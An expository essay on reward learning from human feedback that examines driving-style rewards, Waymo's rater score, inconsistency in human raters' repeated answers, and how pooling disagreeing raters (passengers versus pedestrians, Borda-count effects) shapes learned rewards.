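In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) fit the car to a single "aggressive" style in their experiment, not to individual drivers, although they describe their method as personalised. They used data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. To find scenes in which style matters, they took moments when a human driver had taken over from the automated system and sorted them into categories such as "too conservative". They assembled 4,489 clips of aggressive driving and trained the car with a reward that rises as its planned path gets closer to the one in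 the clip. The reward doesn't use human comparisons, although the method's name suggests that it does.

Human raters were used only at the end, to test the retrained model. Five professional annotators, who regularly label driving styles, compared its paths with the original model's without knowing which was which. They were asked which path better met the style requirement, so they judged how aggressive the driving was and didn't need to approve of it. They rated the retrained model better than or equal to the original in 75% of 199 scenes, compared with 65% for a version trained by ordinary imitation. The researchers had picked scenes where the original model departed most from the desired style.

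In one example from Li and colleagues, vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians or cyclists, are ahead of the car in its lane. The original model stays behind them, but the retrained model overtakes them by crossing into the oncoming lane while another vehicle is approaching. Li and colleagues describe this as more aggressive and efficient. The task gave the five annotators no way to record that the people being overtaken might object.

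In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) limit what a passenger's preferences can change. The car learns three weights, for speed, smooth acceleration and motion sickness, but a fourth weight, for collision risk, stays fixed. A separate safety program checks each planned movement and can override it. The researchers infer preferences from the passenger's emotions, assuming that a passenger prefers whichever of two rides had the higher average emotion score.

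The researchers used formulas to simulate three passengers instead of recruiting human ones, and tested each at low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness. Alice's score depends only on speed. Bob's weighs speed against acceleration and sickness. Zoey's rises with speed until her sickness reaches a threshold, then drops sharply. After 256 training rides per case, the average emotion score had risen in seven of the nine cases.

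One of the two failures shows that a weighted sum can penalise sickness but can't rule it out. The average score for the highly susceptible Zoey fell from 0.746 to −33.25 because one of the four test rides took her over the sickness threshold for several seconds. A real pedestrian might also have a threshold, and accept any gap wider than a metre but nothing narrower.

The learned weights were also a poor guide to what a passenger cared about. Bob's formula takes off four points for each unit of sickness, yet when he was highly susceptible, the software learned a weight of 0.027 for sickness. Hard acceleration causes sickness, so acceleration and speed could account for most of his choices. Anyone who took the weights as Bob's values would wrongly conclude that he hardly minded feeling ill.

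Keeping the collision weight fixed didn't completely separate the passenger's tastes from the safety of others. With the final weights, the safety program intervened in 1.4% to 4.3% of control steps for Alice, compared with 0.6% to 1.3% for Bob. The car had no collisions in these tests, but the road was a straight motorway with no pedestrians. Other drivers counted in the calculation only as objects to avoid hitting.

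### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

Waymo's ratings come from people who scored scenes from real roads. Xu and colleagues describe the raters as trained experts, but their account of the rating process doesn't include the number of raters or how many scored each scene.

Raters choose only among paths proposed by a computer model, which generates up to 64 for the next five seconds. Software narrows these to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12, and the rater picks three to score, including at least one that seems appropriate. A path must score at least 6 out of 10 to count as safe and feasible. Raters deduct two points for a safety fault and one each for needless braking and inefficiency, so a path loses as many points for a near-miss as for the two minor faults together. They may deduct more when several faults occur at once. Waymo set the scale, and so decided how to weigh danger to people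 outside the car against convenience for those inside.

To score a driving model, the software compares the model's planned path with the three rated ones at three and five seconds into the future. A plan that is close enough to a rated path gets that path's score. Outside this tolerance, the score becomes

rater's score × 0.1^(d − 1),

where d is the distance from the rated path divided by the tolerance. The software takes the best match at each of the two moments, averages them and raises any result below 4 to 4.

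The tolerance depends on speed. At 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, it is one metre to either side at three seconds and 1.8 metres at five seconds. A car could therefore pass a pedestrian with one metre to spare where the rated path left two, and still get full marks. Similarly, a plan far from every rated path gets the minimum score of 4, whether it is merely odd or would hit someone.

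The rater score measures something that closeness to a recorded drive does not. Xu and colleagues compared the score with the average distance between a model's planned path and the path the recorded car took, and found only a mild relationship across 19 entries. One entry had one of the smallest average distances but a much lower rater score than most others.

Scores have risen slightly since the 2025 challenge. Poutine, the entry that used the score as a training reward, reached 7.986. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, report 8.135 on the same hidden test scenes, compared with 8.079 for the best earlier published method. They used Alpamayo 1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, and added a small controller that adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences the plan. The gain of 0.056 on a ten-point scale means the plans are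 slightly closer to paths that Waymo's raters approved, but it provides no new information about whether the people in those scenes would approve too.

### Whom a driving reward should serve

Knox and colleagues argue that a driving reward should conform to the interests of its stakeholders, who include passengers, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and society as a whole. They expect the list of stakeholders and the weight given to each group to vary between vehicles, and between places for the same vehicle, because driving cultures differ. A single reward for all cars might therefore be impossible unless it took the local stakeholders as an input.

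They also propose a check that doesn't require people to agree about weights. It takes two drives that everyone would rank the same way and tests whether the reward function ranks them that way too. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination. They presumed, without running a survey, that any reasonable set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. Of the nine published reward functions for which they could do the calculation, seven scored the crash higher.

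A second check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Suppose a reward gives 0 for staying parked, 10 for a successful trip and −90 for a crash. Driving and staying parked are then equally good when the probability of success, p, satisfies

10p − 90(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.9, or nine successful trips for each crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, this reward favours driving as long as the car covers at least 95 kilometres per crash. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

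Checks like these catch gross errors, but they can't show whether path A or path B is better in the invented example, because there is no consensus to compare the reward against. For such cases, a designer would need to measure how well a reward fits the interests of different stakeholders, and in 2021 Knox and colleagues found no research on how to do that. Designers mostly trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied.

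A partial answer has appeared since. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use a measure that compares a reward's rankings with a person's. For a set of paired drives, let P be the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way and Q the number they rank in opposite ways. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

(P − Q) / (P + Q).

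The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and agreement on eight pairs out of ten gives 0.6. The full formula also adjusts for ties. According to Muslimani and colleagues, other measures either need a correct reward to compare against, which designers lack, or don't provide a graded score.

They tested it with 11 specialists in reinforcement learning, who adjusted eight weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. All of them could see the scores that their weights gave to each pair of landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Craft trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is large, but the groups were tiny. The specialists were trying to match the preferences of a "domain expert", who was one of the paper's authors.

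The coefficient measures how well a reward matches the preferences of whoever supplied the comparisons. In the invented example, a reward with the passenger's weights scores 1 against the passenger's answer about A and B, and −1 against the pedestrian's. Both scores are correct, and publishing both would be more informative than most current practice, but they don't establish whose answer should count for more. Muslimani and colleagues leave reconciling several experts' preferences to future work, and don't discuss affected people who aren't experts.

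They also turned the coefficient into a training method and tried it in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. They didn't use a pool of raters. To teach speed, they compared 1,429 pairs of drives by lap time. To teach aggressive and timid styles, they ranked 118 pairs by indicators such as collisions and leaving the track.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, answers that the reward model gets badly wrong keep influencing its weights however far off the model is, but with the new loss their influence fades to almost nothing. In the speed task, the weight on progress rose to 7.0, compared with 0.5 under cross-entropy, and the car's average lap was about seven seconds faster. Muslimani and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method is robust to human error and to answers that depend on something missing from the features. But if most of the raters were passengers, a few pedestrians'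 answers could be indistinguishable from these, and the method would learn to disregard them.

In the aggressive style, the learned weight on collisions fell to nearly zero under both methods. With the new method, the car collided and left the track significantly more often than a car trained on the default reward, but did not finish significantly higher. The timid car, whose collision weight was 2.4 instead of the default 0.5, hit other cars less and finished further back. The 19 opponents in each race were programs, so the collisions hurt nobody. On a public road, a passenger who asked for the aggressive style would lower the collision weight for everyone nearby. Fixing the weight in advance, as Mo and colleagues do, would prevent this, but someone would still have to choose it.

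## When the same rater gives different answers

The driving rewards above assume that a rater has fixed weights and departs from them only at random. Checking this requires at least two answers from the same rater to the same question, and most preference datasets contain only one. If a rater who chose the close pass on Monday would have chosen the wide one on Thursday, training still treats Monday's answer as her preference.

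People often change their preferences when they judge the same replies twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot replies to questions from their own chat histories, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, with a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. The figure was 74% where they had first called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but these were a chatbot's own users judging help with their own questions, so replacing hired raters with affected people wouldn't by itself make the answers stable.

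Few researchers check whether the same person gives the same answer at different times. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, of which only 56 reported such a check.

### Why an answer changes

Response instability is how often a person changes their answer when the same question comes up again. Some answers change because the rater misreads a clip or clicks the wrong button.

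Other changes in a rater's answers happen because she had no ready answer and formed one on the spot, which the psychologist Paul Slovic called the construction of preference. She may notice the car's jerky braking one day and how close it came to the pedestrian the next, and care about both.

A rater may also have no opinion and answer because the form requires it. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they had given months earlier, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recount in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). Finally, a rater may have changed her mind after learning something or thinking further.

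Repeating a question, rewording it and swapping the order of the options can help to tell these causes apart.

| Cause | Same question again | New wording or reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Rare changes, on easy and hard questions alike | No consistent effect |
| Answer built on the spot | Changes mostly on close questions | Answers shift towards whatever the wording makes prominent |
| No opinion | Changes about as often as a coin toss | Answers may follow position on the screen |
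| Change of mind | One switch, after which the new answer holds | The new answer holds |

Because the patterns overlap, they are more useful for interpreting a run of answers than any single one. Distinguishing a lasting switch from a temporary one takes at least three answers. The tests also can't detect when a rater consistently interprets a word differently from the developer. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all of them, even if the developer meant "supportive".

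A basic version of the test is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project.

Asking raters for their reasons is a less reliable check. In an experiment for *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose the better of two chatbot replies and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the reply they had rejected, and they missed 91% of these swaps. One person praised the accuracy of a swapped reply that called Lucifer a planet. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference. The original choices may still have reflected real preferences, since the page showed only one reply and people may trust a form over their own memory.

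### Repeated choices between kidney patients

The best evidence on repeated moral choices comes from questions about who should get a kidney when only one is available. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed answers from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. They presented six of the choices repeatedly, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their features.

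In one of these choices, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependants, had waited five years, was of normal weight and could work ten hours a week afterwards. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependant, had waited seven years, was overweight and could work 30 hours. About 63% of answers favoured A.

The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched the one they gave more often. Stability was at least 99% on the choices where nearly everyone agreed and between 85% and 90% on the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly stable on all six choices.

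Accidental answers don't explain much of this inconsistency, because they would also have shown up on the easy choices, where people almost never changed their answers. The second study also asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. On the controversial choices, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, with a median of eight seconds compared with six otherwise, which suggests difficulty more than haste.

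Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. The study had 1,410 participants, and they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These sessions were about two days apart on average. Patients now differed on up to eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six choices appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four favoured each patient.

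On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, and more often on the harder trade-offs. The measure counts departures from whichever answer a person gave more often, so someone who answered by tossing a coin would average 34 to 38% instability over six to ten showings, not 50%. The 20% rate is more than half of what coin-tossing would produce.

Keswani and colleagues also found that choices were less stable among people who seemed to draw on more features. Some people seemed to rely more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices alone can't show which. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from changes that came from working out what mattered.

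People whose answers were less stable were also harder to predict. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures: how often their answers changed, and how much the models fitted to their separate sessions differed. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors in every group.

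Part of this gap is unavoidable. Even a model that had a person's usual answer to every question would be wrong whenever they departed from it, so a high error rate doesn't prove that the model is wrong about their values. Errors that grow over time are a better sign of real change. For the least stable group, the network's error rose with the number of questions since training in three of the four sessions used for training, whereas random slips at a steady rate would have kept it level.

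Boerstler and colleagues compared people with themselves and with one another. They fitted models to people's answers, then checked how often two models chose the same patient across all possible pairs. In the second study, models of single sessions from the same person agreed 79.6% of the time on average, and models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time. Self-agreement reached only 88.6% even for a simulated person who followed one rule perfectly, because 60 answers don't fully determine a model. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others is small partly because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, which gave them several times as much data as the single-session models.

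### When changed answers cancel out

Inconsistency can be harmless. Suppose 90% of raters truly prefer clip A and 15% of answers flip at random. The share who choose A is

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78.

Clip A still wins easily. Random flips cannot reverse the order in a large pool if fewer than half the answers flip, but they shrink the gap between the two scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, which corrects this kind of shrinkage if the assumed rate is about right.

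If 15% of answers flip, a small majority's lead shrinks by 30%, so detecting a close preference takes about twice as many answers. The flips also shrink strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones. A reward model might therefore rank every pair correctly but still undervalue a pedestrian's safety when it has to be traded against several small gains in speed.

Suppose nobody flips at random, but half the raters always pick clip B because it looks smoother. The other half choose as before, with 90% preferring A. Then only 0.5 × 0.90 = 45% of all raters choose A, and B becomes the preferred clip. With five raters, A would still win a majority about 41% of the time, but with a thousand it would almost never win. Adding raters helps when the errors are random flips, but here it makes the wrong result more likely.

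Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem either, because raters who always pick the smoother clip would give the same answer every time and look like the most reliable in the pool.

In practice, raters fall between these two cases, because they mostly change their answers on close questions. *Aligning to Illusions* tested how much that matters by reversing 30% of the answers used to train reward models. Reversing answers on the closest pairs changed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, compared with 23% for the clearest pairs. This is a worst case, because the experiment reversed every answer in the chosen group. Raters who waver at random would weaken the evidence from close pairs without consistently reversing it.

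### Inconsistent ratings in chatbot data

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in existing data is systematic and doesn't simply average out. They used three measures of inconsistency and two datasets with scores from 0 to 100.

An analysis of PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, examined 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive.

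The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, and judged one to be a real but unsettled view. These proportions are weak evidence of how common each cause is, because the sample included only large discrepancies. The researchers also decided by reading each exchange whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and thanks were classed as non-attitudes.

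The second measure was sensitivity to wording. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of requests meant roughly the same thing but were worded differently, and a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

Two of these pairs show the difference between scatter and bias. For two questions about analysing an app for security flaws, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more raters would average out the scatter in the first pair but would not remove the 15-point difference in the second. Whether that difference is an error depends on whether the two requests are equivalent, and only one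 researcher judged that.

The third measure supports the paper's main claims. It compares how widely a person's scores vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how widely they vary across random sets of that person's scores:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size.

A low ratio means that a person gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than those in the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues call the inconsistency systematic because random error around a shared view would have left the two averages about equal.

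The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, although the paper's abstract presents them as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters. If the halves are the same size and scored the same prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

The abstract also reports that filtering changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a simulation that drew panels of five raters and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%, but the counts do show that verdicts from small panels depend on which raters they are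 drawn from.

A bigger problem is that the ratio isn't based on repeated questions. One rater might score every privacy prompt at about 95, while another gives 15 to a question about how schools store grades and 95 to a request for a named pupil's details. The second rater would get the higher ratio even if she gave exactly the same scores when asked again. She would also have the lower average, because she sees some of the prompts as harmless. Some of the link between consistency and severity could therefore come from people who judge by topic alone.

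### Whether to drop inconsistent raters

Dropping inconsistent raters makes sense if their answers are just noise, as when someone scores the same greeting at both 10 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic and psychological traits did little to explain who was inconsistent in PluriHarms, so dropping those raters might not remove any recognisable group.

Filtering raters by the stability of their answers could still remove a point of view. In PluriHarms, it would remove many of the more permissive raters. In the kidney study, the people with the most stable answers tended to use fewer features of the patients, so the filter would favour judgements based on less information.

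An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Of 100 raters, half judge driving clips only by smoothness and always give the same answer, and 40% of them choose clip A. The other half also consider speed and the gap left for the pedestrian. Of these, 70% prefer A, but a fifth of their answers flip at random, so only 62% choose it.

| Raters included | Share for clip A |
|---|---|
| Everyone, with no random flips | 55% |
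| Everyone, with the flips | 51% |
| Only raters who never waver | 40% |

Raters' changed answers move the result by 4 points and leave A ahead. Filtering for consistency moves it by another 11 points and reverses the order. Filtering distorts the result more than the changed answers do here, because raters who pay attention to the pedestrian are more likely to waver.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) takes a gentler approach. Its participants choose suitable actions for a robot in various scenes, and everyone answers the same 20 of the 1,800 scenarios twice. The paper then weights each person's answers by their consistency on those 20. No one's answers are discarded entirely, but in the example above, weighting would still push the result towards the people who judge by smoothness.

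Other researchers drop questions instead of people. After its three-day retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 pairs on which a rater had called one reply much better. Its reward model predicted 72.8% of these choices correctly, but that figure doesn't cover the harder choices. Boerstler and colleagues point out that hard choices are the most informative about where a person draws the line.

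Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting improves the trained system. Whichever a developer uses, it would be sensible to report results with and without it, and to check whether the excluded people tend to share the same views. When raters weigh many features, Keswani and colleagues suggest showing them their conflicting answers. Interviews, in which people sometimes revise an answer as they talk it through, could also help distinguish a slip from a change of mind.

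### What the rater expects the car to do

A rater may also answer differently because she has learned something about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with clips of simulated driving. One group first watched the car drive well and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. A third saw neither video.

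Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, but in each pair one clip was faster and left less room for error. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving. If you pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash leans more towards caution is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. The group that saw neither video didn't differ significantly from the other two.

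The analysis used 46 people per group and included only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Watching a crash might also make people more cautious in general, without changing their beliefs about this particular car. Even so, their answers depended on something outside the clips.

This bears on a dispute about what people judge when they compare clips. The standard model adds up the rewards within each clip. In 2024, Knox and colleagues argued for a different model based on regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. Knox is also one of Dandekar's co-authors. The regret model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward at each moment with the action's advantage:

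advantage = value of the action taken − value of the best action.

Both values assume perfect behaviour afterwards. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every other action. Dandekar and colleagues propose a third version, in which the rater instead assumes the system will behave as she expects it to.

Their example, put in driving terms, shows how the three models differ. A car is behind a slow lorry. In one clip it stays there, which is worth 0. In the other it pulls out to overtake, and the clip ends before we see whether it succeeds. Overtaking is worth 10 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails. Suppose one rater thinks this car would fail seven times in ten. Overtaking is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 to her. If the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies differences in value by 0.2, the models' predictions are as follows.

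| What the rater judges | Lead of overtaking over waiting | Chance of choosing the overtaking clip |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards within the clip | 0 | 50% |
| Regret, assuming perfect driving afterwards | 10 | 88% |
| Expected result with this car | −4 | 31% |

The experiment is evidence against the simple versions of the first two models, since neither includes what a rater believes about the car. It doesn't settle whether people generally judge by reward or by regret. Raters were told in the instructions that their answers would improve the car, which may have encouraged them to think beyond the clips.

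Preferences that assume an agent will make no mistakes can produce a worse policy. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that crosses a grid beside a cliff and sometimes moves at random. When half of its moves were random, training on preferences that assumed no random moves gave an average return of −8.45, while preferences that assumed the correct rate gave −7.36. When no moves were random, the correct assumption gave 7.92, and assuming that half were random gave 3.47. The correct assumption gave the best return at three of the four error rates tested, but not when 10% of moves were random.

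The researchers recommend telling raters about a system's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of rating. As the system improves, a well-informed rater should change some of her answers about the same clips. A test based on repeated questions would count these changes as instability, and a developer who filtered raters by consistency would penalise her for taking the improvements into account.

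### Variation as a weak preference

Random-utility models, such as the Bradley-Terry model, address much of this worry. They assume that an option's value to a person varies from one occasion to the next around a stable average. If someone chooses A over B on 75% of occasions, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, which represents a mild preference. Under this model, changed answers help measure the strength of a preference and don't count as mistakes.

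The kidney studies partly support this. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much priority that person gave each patient. On controversial choices, people answered more consistently when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern when they estimated the scores only from choices that weren't repeated, so it isn't just a result of how the scores were fitted.

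Ghafouri and colleagues accept the reply where people are weighing considerations that matter to them and the balance shifts from day to day. They reject it for non-attitudes and for answers that follow wording or screen position. In the reactor example, a random-utility model could treat a difference in phrasing as a difference in value. For non-attitudes, it may return a score gap near zero, as it would for someone who has thought hard and finds the options equal. A developer might accept a tie from the person who has thought hard, but would do better to ask someone else when the rater has no real view.

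The reply also depends on having repeated answers from each rater. If each rater answers only once and 75% choose A, we can't tell whether everyone mildly prefers A or three-quarters always choose it and the rest never do. In one of the repeated kidney choices, 52.9% of answers favoured patient A, but people gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time. If they had chosen at random, that figure would have been about 60%. Most people therefore had fairly steady views that conflicted with each other, rather than being indifferent.

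Even when the reply holds, changing answers reflect how strongly the rater feels, not how much is at stake. Boerstler and colleagues note that a person who finds two patients equally deserving can choose either one on different days and still be following a consistent strategy. The patients would still care which of them got the kidney.

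## When a small group of raters disagrees

Most people in the kidney studies held fairly steady views that conflicted with other people's. Asking each person more questions would have measured those views more precisely but wouldn't have reduced the disagreement. A developer who fits one reward model to a pool of raters who disagree still gets a single score for each behaviour. That score depends on who was in the pool and on how the fitting procedure combines their answers.

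### What a pool of 40 can miss

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Suppose a carmaker also recruits 40 raters, drawing them at random from everyone its cars affect, and 5% of those people use a wheelchair. The chance that the pool contains no wheelchair users is

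0.95⁴⁰ = 0.13.

If 5% of the people affected by a decision use wheelchairs, a random pool of 40 raters has a 40% chance of including at most one wheelchair user, and one person can't show how wheelchair users differ among themselves. The pool would need 59 raters to bring the chance of including no wheelchair users below 5%. Real pools are usually less representative than a random sample, because developers recruit from people who want the work.

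Collecting more answers from each rater helps less than it seems to. Someone who is more cautious than average about one clip tends to be cautious about others, so her answers partly repeat the same information. If n raters give m answers each, and any two answers by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, they are as informative about the average view as this many independent answers:

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

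If 40 raters give 1,000 answers each, and the correlation between answers from the same rater is 0.1, their 40,000 answers are equivalent to 40,000 / 100.9, or 396, independent ones. For an evenly split question, the margin of error is about five percentage points, but a developer who treated all 40,000 answers as independent would calculate half a point. Collecting more answers from the same 40 raters could not raise the equivalent number above 40 / 0.1 = 400. If 400 raters gave 100 answers each instead, the 40,000 answers would be equivalent to about 3,670 independent ones.

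Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how much the choice of raters matters. Their data include ratings of 21 language models by 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The researchers drew small panels from a US sample recruited to mirror the census, let each panel pick its highest-rated model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model with a lower average rating, and all-male panels tended to pick models that suited other people less well. Judged only by the average rating across the whole sample, panels of 100 white participants picked better models than representative panels did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

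### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers, but that doesn't seem to explain the figure. A second group, who hadn't taken the screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so most disagreements never showed up in the data. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built a similar dataset for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and found that researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time.

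An average agreement rate of 73% doesn't show where the disagreement lies. Two raters will agree that often if every comparison splits 84 to 16, or if 46% of comparisons are unanimous and the rest split evenly. The first pattern could come from people who share a ranking and make mistakes, while the second suggests that, on about half the questions, raters either fall into opposing camps or have no real views. Raters may also be reading a word such as "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the developer should then fix the instructions before modelling the difference as a clash of values.

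PRISM covers a much broader group of people than the early datasets, and its researchers asked participants to discuss their values and controversial topics, where disagreement is likely. No model came close to satisfying everyone. US participants chose the most popular model's reply at most 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Rankings also varied by region. One model fell seven places when the researchers counted only participants in Asia, and another rose seven when they counted only those in Africa. Regional differences in what people asked about could explain some of this, but Kirk and colleagues found that differences persisted among people who had asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists.

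Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 of the same people to compare four models. Participants preferred the most popular model's opening reply in 31.8% of trials and the least popular model's in 17.7%. Some of this spread arises because individuals are inconsistent in their own choices. When participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time.

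### One score for passengers and pedestrians

Some research treats all disagreement among raters as error. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on the answers of 100 scripted raters. The scripts varied in how short-sighted and error-prone they were, but they all computed their answers from the same true reward, so smoothing out their differences brought the reward model closer to that reward. The same reasoning doesn't apply to passengers and pedestrians, because they have no common reward for a model to recover.

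Take an invented case in which a car can use a faster route that takes it close to a pedestrian. Nine passengers each gain 1 unit of welfare from the faster route, and the pedestrian loses 20. If everyone chooses what is better for them, comparisons favour the faster route 9 to 1, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of

ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2.

Average welfare changes by

(9 × 1 − 20) / 10 = −1.1.

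The reward model fits the comparisons perfectly but recommends the route that does more harm than good. If the pedestrian lost only 0.5, average welfare would rise by 0.85, but the comparisons would be identical, so no number of extra comparisons could distinguish the two situations.

Training can then turn a moderate lead into near-certainty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard formula for the policy that training aims at:

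new chance of an option ∝ old chance × exp(k × score),

where k grows as the developer relaxes the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If the car began by taking each route half the time, it would take the faster one 90% of the time with k at 1, and 99.9% of the time with k at 3. The pedestrian's objection, which was a tenth of the data, would have almost no effect on the car's behaviour.

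### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as whether she is a passenger or a pedestrian. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to data with hidden context ranks options by their Borda count, a term taken from a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another option picked at random.

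The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model free to give each option any score. Halpern and colleagues show why it works. At the best fit, nudging an option's score up or down can't reduce the loss, which requires that

Borda count of A = average over options Z of σ(score of A − score of Z),

where σ converts a score difference into a Bradley-Terry probability. The right-hand side rises whenever A's score rises, so the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

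This rule doesn't always pick the majority's first choice. In another invented example, a car can pass a pedestrian closely, pass her widely or wait behind her. Sixty per cent of raters rank these options, from best to worst, as close, wide, wait. The other 40% rank them wide, wait, close.

| Manoeuvre | Share preferring it to the other two | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 60% over wide, 60% over wait | 60% | 0 |
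| Wide pass | 40% over close, 100% over wait | 70% | 0.30 |
| Wait | 40% over close, 0% over wide | 20% | −1.24 |

The wide pass gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the close one. The close pass would have come first if the developer had never shown clips of the car waiting, so the result depends on which behaviours the developer shows raters. It also depends on how the developer prepares the data. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce each comparison to its majority answer before fitting, and here that would rank the close pass first.

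Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% falsely ranked the wide pass last, its average would drop to 40% and the close pass would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that preference-based reward learning inherits this well-known weakness of Borda voting.

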